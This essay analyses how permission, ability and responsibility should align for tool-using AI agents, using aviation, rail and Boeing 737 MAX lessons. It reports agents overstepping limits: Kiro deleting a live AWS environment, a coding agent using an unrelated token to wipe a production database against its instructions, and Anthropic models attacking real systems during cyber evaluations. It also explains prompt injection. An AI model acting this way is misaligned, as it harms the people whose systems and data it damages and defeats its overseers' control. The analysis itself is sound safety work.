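# Who answers for what AI agents are permitted to do: lessons from aviation, rail and industrial automation

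## What permission, ability and responsibility mean, and how they should fit together

A tool-using agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies use these agents to fix software, answer customers and move money. Each agent acts with someone's permission, and someone has to answer for any damage it does. These may be two different people, and neither may have had much influence over the act. Aviation, railways and the process industries (chemical plants, refineries, power stations) have faced this problem for decades, since machines took over some of the work of pilots, drivers and operators. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from engineers and psychologists who studied cockpits, control rooms and cars.

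In a hypothetical case, an online shop lets an agent read complaints and pay refunds of up to $500 without asking anyone. It pays about 1,200 refunds a day. A clerk supervises the agent by watching a scrolling list that gives each refund's order number, amount and a one-line reason. The clerk can cancel any refund in the ten minutes before the money leaves. A customer writes that a $480 coffee machine arrived broken and has been posted back. The warehouse's records show that nothing has been returned, but neither the agent nor the clerk can open them. The refund goes out, and a week later a manager asks why the clerk did not stop it.

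*Authority* is what an actor, human or machine, may do. The agent may pay refunds up to $500, and the clerk may cancel them. The agent's authority is also a *permission*, which is authority that a computer system enforces. The payment system accepts an order for $480 and rejects one for $600. Software uses a permission by presenting a *credential*, which is a password, key or token. *Ability* is the skill, information, time and means to do a task properly in the situation at hand. The clerk may be a very good judge of refunds in general but still lack the time to judge 1,200 of them in an eight-hour shift, at 24 seconds each, or the information to judge one when the warehouse record is missing.

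*Control* is actual influence over what happens, as distinct from the right to have it. If the clerk had cancelled the payment, that would have been an *override*, in which one party cancels or replaces what the other is doing. If the clerk had switched the agent off and carried on by hand, that would have been a *handover* of control from machine to human. The clerk did neither, so the agent had nearly all the control over the $480.

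*Responsibility* is the duty, fixed beforehand, to see that a task goes well, like the duty in the clerk's job description. *Accountability*, or answering for an outcome, means having to explain, pay or take a punishment afterwards. Everyday English uses "responsible" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. The *provider* is the company that made the AI system, and the *deployer* is the company that put it to use, here the shop. The shop is also the agent's *principal*, the organisation on whose behalf it acts.

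*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide on paper, while real authority belongs to whoever holds the information and the initiative. Real authority is close to what engineers call control. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain it while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the clerk's case, the clerk has the sign-off, but the agent has the complaint and a ten-minute head start in acting on it.

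### The Flemisch inequality

How should these things fit together? Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, apply to AI systems an ordering that the engineer Frank Flemisch and others had worked out for automated vehicles. An actor's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

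Permission, ability and responsibility are easiest to think of as lists of tasks, one inside the other, because nobody measures them on a scale. Everything someone has to answer for should be on the list of things they may do, and everything on that list should be on the list of things they can do properly.

Responsibility should not exceed authority, mostly as a matter of fairness, because a person who had no right to change the outcome should not have a duty to get it right. The reason to keep authority within ability is mostly safety, since an actor with the right to do something it does badly will eventually do it badly. Together, these limits mean that responsibility should not exceed ability either.

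The inequality allows ability to exceed authority. An off-duty pilot travelling as a passenger has the ability to fly but no authority to do so, and that is fine. But this gap tends not to last. People who think highly of their own skill want the authority to match, and others may blame someone who was free and able to help and did not. More ability therefore tends to lead to more authority, which in turn leads to more responsibility. Something similar probably happens with AI agents. A model that handles small refunds well is an obvious candidate to handle large ones, even if nobody has checked that it can.

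The clerk is responsible for seeing that all 1,200 refunds are correct, but has the authority only to cancel them one at a time. The clerk cannot lower the $500 limit, slow the agent down or get access to the warehouse records, so responsibility exceeds authority for the refunds as a whole. For the single refund of $480, authority exceeded ability, because the clerk had the right to cancel it but lacked the time and information to know that they should.

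A person given final authority must also be able to exercise it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. Whether a person can exercise authority over AI agents depends partly on how many they oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), borrows the idea of *span of control* from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. For agents, it is the number one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. This number will vary with the goal and the field, and it will be smaller where mistakes are more serious.

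The agent fails the test more simply, because its authority exceeds its ability. It may pay $480 on any complaint, but it can judge only how the complaint is worded and can't check where the parcel is. The same agent might be adequate for a $15 phone case that the shop would never ask to have back, because ability depends on the task as well as the actor. The shop could fix the mismatch by lowering the payment limit or by giving the agent access to the warehouse records. It could also install an *interlock*, a mechanism that makes an unsafe combination of actions impossible whatever the operator wants. In this case, the payment system would release no money for a returned item until the warehouse had scanned the parcel.

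### Who stands behind the machine

The literature does not quite agree on whether an agent can bear responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, and intend their framework to cover delegation to AI systems as well as to humans. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues grant machines ability and authority but treat responsibility as a quality that only humans have, so responsibility for whatever a machine does must be traced back to engineers, designers, operators, users or managers. The narrower view seems more workable, because the shop can retrain an agent or switch it off but cannot fine it, and an agent has no savings from which to repay $480. When people speak of a machine's responsibility, they are using shorthand for that of the people and organisations behind it.

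Those people mostly do their part before or after the event. Designers decide what the machine can do, managers decide what it may do and who watches it, and investigators later decide who should have acted differently. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, give rules of engagement as a past example of such control. Societies and organisations write the rules, armies train soldiers in them or build them into computers, someone applies them, and a court may examine the result. In the refund case, somebody set the $500 limit, somebody chose to have one clerk and somebody left out the link to the warehouse, possibly all in the same meeting months earlier. The manager who questions the clerk overlooks those earlier decisions.

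The people behind a machine seldom settle in advance exactly how they share responsibility for what it does. With horses, custom puts most of the responsibility on the rider, and the breeder or owner shares it only if the animal behaves outside the range that people accept in a horse. By a similar convention, a machine's developers are responsible for making it behave correctly within the state of the art, and its operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes. Usually, only courts divide responsibility into percentages. The convention works tolerably when a manual describes correct use, but it is much less clear what would count as incorrect use of an agent that takes instructions in ordinary sentences.

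### Double binds and other mismatches

A *mismatch* is any case in which someone's authority exceeds their ability, or their responsibility exceeds their authority or ability. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a report on how complex systems fail, describes one kind of mismatch as a responsibility-authority *double bind*, in which practitioners are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. Whatever they choose, someone with hindsight can call it an error.

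In their account of machine advice, a computer proposes a diagnosis and the human operator remains responsible for the result. If the operator rejects correct advice or follows inadequate advice, that counts as an error. It also counts as an error if the operator rightly distrusts the advice but fails to solve the problem unaided. Someone who knows the outcome can always say what the operator should have done, but the operator had to choose with the evidence available at the time.

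The operator is formally free to disagree, but Woods and colleagues argue that the machine has taken over the effective authority, because it controls how the problem gets solved and the human mostly feeds it data. They cite the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who made it a premise of good automation that people who remain responsible for safety must also keep effective authority. A cancel button is therefore not enough to give a clerk that authority. A clerk who cancels a refund on a hunch gets a complaint from an honest customer, one who lets it through is questioned by the manager, and one who stops to investigate lets forty others go by unread. Field studies have found power plant workers in much the same position.

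The refund case contains most of the ways in which the terms can come apart:

| Mismatch | What has come apart | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| A machine may do more than it can do properly | Authority exceeds ability | The agent pays $480 on a claim it cannot check |
| A person is responsible without the authority to change the outcome | Responsibility exceeds authority | The clerk answers for 1,200 refunds a day but cannot lower the limit or slow the agent |
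| A person has the authority but no time or information to use it | Authority exceeds ability, and responsibility usually does too | The clerk may cancel any refund, with 24 seconds and no warehouse record |
| Nobody can find a person who answers for the action | Responsibility is missing | The employee who set up the agent has left the shop, and the agent's credential still works |

The last row satisfies the inequality, because when nobody has any responsibility, responsibility cannot be greater than authority. A shop could therefore comply by making nobody responsible for anything. So the rule needs a second requirement, that for every action at least one person has some responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a requirement of this kind, that each action of an AI system be explicitly linked to a human who is aware of their moral responsibility.

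*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes building the link with separate records of ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, and delegation, which gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times, using an unforgeable token that names her as the issuer. This would deal with the departed employee, since a permission without a current owner would stand out, but it would not help the clerk. A name on file makes it easy to find someone to blame, and if that person could not have controlled the agent, the record only creates a *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

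### Breaking the rule on purpose

The engineers who worked out the inequality knowingly broke it in HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars. In their emergency scenario, danger develops faster than the driver can react. A driver who has fallen asleep is in a similar position. The car switches itself to full automation and handles the situation, but the driver keeps the right to take back control at any moment, even when least fit to do so. The driver's authority therefore exceeds their ability. The engineers accepted this because liability and traffic law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Flemisch and colleagues discuss, similarly requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times.

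"The law said so" explains the designers' choice but does not show that the choice was a good one. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, test the common principle that the human must have final authority over the automation, and conclude that whether it is correct depends on the context. One of their examples is a car whose driver has not noticed that the vehicle in front is braking hard. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Write *d* for the probability that it recognises the danger, *n* for the probability that it recognises that the driver is doing nothing, and *r* for the probability that a warned driver reacts properly. If the two recognition steps fail independently, then:

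- a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *n* × *r*
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d* × *n*

Since *r* is at most 1, braking never does worse than warning when the danger is real. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, the warning works in about 65% of cases and the brakes in about 93%. Both designs misfire equally often when the computer wrongly detects a danger on a clear road, but a false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while false braking may get the car hit from behind. How much that matters depends on how common false alarms are and how bad a needless stop is compared with a crash, which the two formulas don't include.

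The same reasoning offers a better defence of the HAVEit exception than the legal one. An override is useful when the driver is alert and the automation is wrong, but dangerous when the driver is sleepy and the automation is right. A car that could reliably distinguish these situations could allow the override only in the first. If it cannot, it can only give alert drivers an override by giving sleepy drivers one too. Whether the benefit justifies the risk is an empirical question, and the answer can change as the automation improves.

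So authority beyond ability can be a reasoned choice, if somebody has made the comparison and the extra authority protects against a particular failure. It also helps if a misuse can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to outsiders than on drafting an email, because only the draft can still be discarded. By that standard, the clerk's cancel button is acceptable, because a mistaken cancellation can be put right with an apology and a second payment. The shop goes wrong when it treats the button as proof that the clerk was in control. Extra authority may add some safety, but it is hard to see the benefit of extra responsibility if the person who carries it can do nothing with it.

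The inequality should be applied at the last point where the person had a real choice. A drunk driver may have been unable to avoid a crash when it happened, but almost everyone still holds the driver responsible. Flemisch and colleagues use this case to explain an idea from the philosophy of free will, that people can be to blame for what they could not help in the moment if they could have done something earlier to prevent it. The driver chose to drink knowing that a drive lay ahead, so the case does not refute the inequality. The shop's last real choice was whether to let an agent refund returns without sight of the warehouse, and it had both the authority and the ability to decide otherwise. The clerk's only comparable choice, if it counts as one, was whether to accept the job.

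### Where the comparison with aircraft and trains is weak

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that the solutions of medicine and aviation safety carry over easily to AI, because AI systems can learn, even their programmers may be unable to explain them, they affect people who never chose to use them, and they act with little supervision. The third reason distinguishes AI from aviation less well than the others, since aircraft can also kill people on the ground. For tool-using agents, the features that most weaken the comparison are open-ended tasks, plain-language instructions and ease of copying.

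*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that older automated systems work within fixed sets of actions and predefined workflows. An autopilot holds an altitude, whereas an agent may be told to "sort out this customer's problem" and given a good deal of discretion over how to do it. This makes the inequality hard to apply in practice. An engineer can list what a train may do and test whether it does each item properly, but the list for an open-ended task would be endless, so nobody can confirm in advance that authority stays within ability. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a scheme for authorising agents, argues that constraining everything an agent might do is difficult, but constraining which resources it can reach is easier. The shop's $500 limit is one such constraint. It caps the loss on each refund but does not prevent an unjustified refund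 of $480.

Vague instructions predate AI. Woods and colleagues, writing about procedures for human operators, argue that language always leaves things out, that listeners fill the gaps from their knowledge of the world, and that trying to remove every ambiguity is a mistake. In a cockpit, though, a trained pilot fills the gaps in the procedure and gives the autopilot a number. An AI agent fills the gaps itself, and the person who instructed it may learn only afterwards how it did so.

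Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and extracted 6,623 complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. In 7.5% of these, the agent had acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Those shares don't measure how common such failures are, since people post about what annoys or shocks them. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users about all the failure types, the Reddit ranking was unrelated to what those users had experienced. The users' ratings are more troubling for anyone in the clerk's position, because the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. However, complaints that agents ignored instructions or departed from plans fell from about 31% of the total to about 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, so this difference from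 older machines may be shrinking.

Rail and aviation offer the least help with the ease of copying agents. A second train needs steel, a free stretch of track and a licensed driver, while a second agent needs only computing time. The closest older parallel is probably the stock market, where bots made about three-quarters of US trades by 2018. Flemisch and colleagues observe that a trader with a useful bot can copy it without limit, until speed and scale exceed what humans can manage. On May 6, 2010, large numbers of such bots contributed to a sudden crash, and regulators later added new rules. On a smaller scale, the refund shop can start another agent the same afternoon if orders double, but unless it also hires another clerk, the 24 seconds fall to 12.

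## How an AI agent comes to hold more permission than its task needs

Somebody at the shop had set the refund agent's $500 limit. Many agents have no limit of their own. They run under the login of the person who started them and can do whatever that person can do, which is usually far more than the task requires.

### From a request to a changed system

Suppose an employee of the same shop tells an office agent to send the October sales figures to the accountants. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five layers in such a system: the person, the organisation that configures the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts for parts of the work, and the tools at the far end. For the sales figures, the steps are roughly these:

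1. The shop has already chosen a model, listed the tools it may call and supplied a credential.
2. The model reads the employee's sentence along with descriptions of the tools, and writes a structured request, such as one for all orders from October 1 to 31.
3. An ordinary program around the model, the runtime, attaches the credential and sends the request to the order system.
4. The order system checks whose credential it is (authentication) and whether the holder may do this (authorisation), then carries out the request.
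5. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model picks its next step.

The order system receives only a request and a credential, not the employee's sentence, so the check in step 4 compares the action with the credential and not with the task. The credential would have been just as valid if the model had sent a request to delete October's orders. Surapani and colleagues argue that the check should also establish whether the right person delegated this particular action for this purpose. That is difficult when the system making the final check has the least information about what the employee wanted.

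### Forty permissions for a task that needs three

An AI agent usually holds every permission its task needs, along with others it doesn't need. Somebody granted some of these extra permissions on purpose, although the task doesn't use them. The rest are permissions that nobody intended the agent to have.

Say the employee has 40 permissions, including the rights to change prices, pay suppliers and delete customer accounts. Sending the figures requires three permissions: reading orders, saving a file and sending an email. The employee would also be happy for the agent to look at the product catalogue and last month's report, so *I* contains five. An agent using the employee's login has all 40, of which 35 are unintended and two are intended but unnecessary. The agent then starts a sub-agent to add up the orders, and the sub-agent needs only the right to read them.

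| How permissions pass down | Agent holds | Sub-agent holds | Unneeded permissions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on all 40 at both steps | 40 | 40 | 37 + 39 = 76 |
| Narrow only for the sub-agent | 40 | 1 | 37 + 0 = 37 |
| Narrow only for the agent | 3 | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Narrow at each step | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Narrowing an agent's permissions early removes most of the excess, because the agent cannot pass on permissions it does not hold. Narrowing them again for each sub-agent matters more as the number of sub-agents grows. Ten sub-agents that each need one permission would hold 390 unneeded permissions between them if each received all 40, and 20 if each received three.

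A simple count of permissions is a poor measure of risk because it gives the right to read the catalogue the same weight as the right to pay suppliers, and it leaves out combinations. Forty permissions form 780 pairs. Three permissions form only three pairs, but one of them is already risky, because an agent that can read orders and send email can send customers' addresses to a stranger unless it can email only the accountants. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effects of permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

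The employee has 40 permissions because the job involves many tasks over a year, and because the shop trusts its staff to leave most of those permissions unused at any given time. Someone presumably matched the permissions to the employee's ability, but no one matched them to the ability of the agent that inherits them. The agent's authority can therefore exceed its ability without anyone deciding to break the rule against this.

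Companies often bundle permissions into a *role*, such as "warehouse manager", and a mistake in the bundle affects everyone who has the role and every agent working under their logins. A sub-agent with its own credential can also hold permissions that its parent lacks.

An agent can also hold permission for longer than its task needs. When the task ends, *N* is empty and everything the agent still holds is excess. If sending the figures takes ten minutes and the credential lasts 90 days, the task needs the credential for ten of its 129,600 minutes. For the rest of that period, the credential may sit in a file where another program can find it.

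### The confused deputy

Excess permission is more worrying because someone other than its rightful holder can direct its use. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

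The compiler had permission to access that file, although the customer did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular write.

None of the obvious repairs works well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging notes anywhere in the system directory, but some users have good reason to put them there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Hardy points out that the code for writing the notes was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody widened the compiler's permission for an unrelated purpose. (Hardy's own solution was a kind of narrow credential that names a file and carries the right to write to it.)

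The shop's refund agent could easily become a confused deputy, because it can read every customer's complaint, while customers should see only their own. A customer who gets it to reveal someone else's complaint has used the agent's access to read something they aren't permitted to see.

A stranger can get the same result without talking to the agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text. Developers train models to follow some parts and only read others, but the format doesn't enforce the difference. If a web page or an email contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may act on it. The runtime then attaches the employee's credential to the resulting request, as it would to any other, and the order system accepts it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused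 deputy problem, in which text from an untrusted source is acted on with the user's authority. An email inbox is a particular problem because the agent has permission to read it and anyone can send mail to it.

An agent is harder to protect from misdirection than the compiler was. Tymshare's customer could supply a file name in one known place, and a patient engineer could have checked every point at which the compiler wrote to a file. An agent may take direction from any sentence it reads, and the sentence can do harm without being malicious. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, links trouble on Amazon's retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. The damage a bad sentence can do depends largely on *H*. A sales agent that follows a planted instruction can misuse three permissions if the shop has narrowed them, and 40 if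 it has not.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI coding agent, in July 2025 and set a goal of having 80 percent of its developers use it every week. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, that Kiro chose to delete the environment in which the system ran and rebuild it. The resulting 13-hour disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

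AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers involved did not need a second approval. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". At most one person, instead of the usual two, checked the deletion before Kiro carried it out, and possibly nobody did.

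Amazon rejects this account. In its published reply, it attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer asked about it. It also told the Financial Times, as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

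The competing explanations for the December outage can both be true. Amazon describes a gap between *H* and *I*, because the role contained more permissions than anyone had intended. The Financial Times describes a gap between *I* and *N*, because AWS deliberately gave AI tools all their operators' permissions, whether or not the task required them. An engineer's role was too wide, and the agent inherited all of it. Correcting the role would reduce the engineer's permissions to what was intended, but an agent that inherits them would still hold far more than most tasks need.

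Amazon's published reply does not mention Kiro's deletion of the environment or how long the disruption lasted, beyond calling it brief. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Amazon also compares Kiro with other developer tools, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, whereas Kiro reportedly chose that step itself. Amazon does not make clear whether Kiro asked for authorisation on this occasion, or whether the "user" in "user error" was the person who set up the role or the person who ran the agent.

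The other account has gaps too. The Decoder's version of it omits the engineers' instruction to Kiro, so it is hard to judge how strange it was for Kiro to rebuild the environment from scratch. Rebuilding is common in cloud computing and would have been unremarkable on a test system. Saying "the AI decided" also does not explain why the engineers were exempt from the second approval, or who exempted them. An engineer with the same role and no reviewer could have made the same mistake by hand.

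Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems (the live systems customers use) and added staff training. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the cause was simple user error. The objection seems only partly fair, because peer review also catches human mistakes. But peer review only adds a check by another person and does not reduce the agent's permissions.

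Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after a series of failures on its retail site. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's "user error", which Amazon's systems had allowed to have a "broader impact than it should have". CNBC reported that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

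### A token in an unrelated file

AWS had chosen to let Kiro use the engineers' permissions, but in a case from April 2026, nobody gave the agent the credential it used.

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. His *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the live system. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It needed a token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. A single request deleted the live database, and apparently its backups, in nine seconds.

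The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive steps unless the user asked for them. Nobody had given it authority for any deletion, but it had found a permission to delete everything. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards whether or not that reason influenced what it did.

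Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could restrict a token to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the widest token. They may mean different things by a narrower token, since Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works and Crane wanted limits on what it could do. A token for the live project alone might still have been able to delete that project's database. Even a careful customer will end up with more permission than the task needs if the provider offers nothing narrower.

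Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that a person could undo them. The company had built this protection around the way people usually work, but the agent had access to an older route without the delay, and used it. Railway has since added the delay there.

Reports of similar accidents are easy to find but vary in quality. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one in July 2026 and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a Swedish newspaper's story that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead, and Priestley (2026)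 reports its denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, so this should not count as an established case. These stories also can't show how often such accidents happen, because few people write about an agent that held too much permission and did nothing with it.

### When a test reaches the real world

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a related problem in its own tests. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had left the connection open, and neither company noticed until July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

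Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which models had broken into real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
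- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Here a network setting increased *H*, and the models increased it further by collecting credentials. *I* was vague because none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a legitimate target, partly because the model could reach it. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

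In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind, describing biased reasoning and recklessness, most seriously in Mythos 5, and admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents. These conclusions are compatible, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' behaviour determined how they used it.

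Anthropic also tested whether an instruction could substitute for the missing barrier. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

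## When automation is trusted with more than it can do reliably

PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a permission that nobody had meant to give it. Engineers can also deliberately give a machine more authority without checking that it is reliable enough. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight-control software, repeatedly forced down the noses of two nearly new airliners. They crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

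### What MCAS did

The MAX was an update of an older 737, with larger engines that Boeing had to mount further forward and higher up. As a result, the control column would have felt too light at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS corrected this by pivoting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

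The software that Boeing delivered worked like this:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. One of two computers was in charge on each flight, and its copy of MCAS read only the vane on its own side.
2. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
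3. When the reading fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with an electric trim switch on the control column. This also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in balance. A pilot who released it too early left part of the movement in place, and MCAS added the next movement on top. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit.

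On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. The pilot then had three ways to recover, which were to trim all the way back, cut power to the stabiliser's motor, or leave the trim switch alone so that nothing reset MCAS. Few pilots would have thought of leaving the switch alone, since their manuals did not describe MCAS.

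### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

MCAS was originally meant to act only at high speed and in unusually hard manoeuvres, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots later found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, the programme's leaders approved a version that also worked at lower speeds, with the 2.5-degree limit. Some increase was to be expected, because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed, but there was no matching increase in the evidence that the system was safe.

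| | Original design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Speeds at which it acts | High | High and low |
| Uncorrected activations needed to reach 4.2° | 7 | 2 |
| Angle-of-attack vanes read | 1 | 1 |
| Largest unwanted movement tried in the simulator | 0.6° | 0.6° |
| Official severity of an unwanted activation | Major | Major |

The last row mattered most, because the severity class determines how much proof a manufacturer needs. A "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a "hazardous" one up to once in ten million, a limit that generally requires two sensors. The "major" classification also meant that Boeing did not have to trace what happens when a single part breaks. KNKT found that nobody had simulated the full 2.5 degrees, repeated activations or a false reading from a vane. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had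 discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single activation because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

The vane was fairly reliable. Boeing counted 25 false or unexplained stall warnings on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by vane failures. That is about one per 9.6 million hours, close to the hazardous standard. KNKT's estimate for the MAX alone is one per million hours, but it rests on a single failure. But Boeing lacked evidence about what would happen after a bad reading and whether an ordinary crew could cope.

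Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. An international panel of regulators later found no studies to support the FAA's reaction times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, discovered that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents but apparently never told the FAA. One slow reaction in a difficult turn does not prove much, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

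Some engineers did ask the right questions. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. In June 2016, after a test pilot struggled to trim against MCAS, a colleague wrote that a pilot who fought it might eventually have "a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not otherwise consider it a safety issue. Another believed, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down if it received a faulty reading. Boeing had built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for a military tanker. It read at least two vanes, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back.

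The people who approved the stronger version knew little about it. The chief project engineer told the House Committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one vane and could act repeatedly. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider range but did not update the main safety document on the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. A month later it delegated approval of the stabiliser document too.

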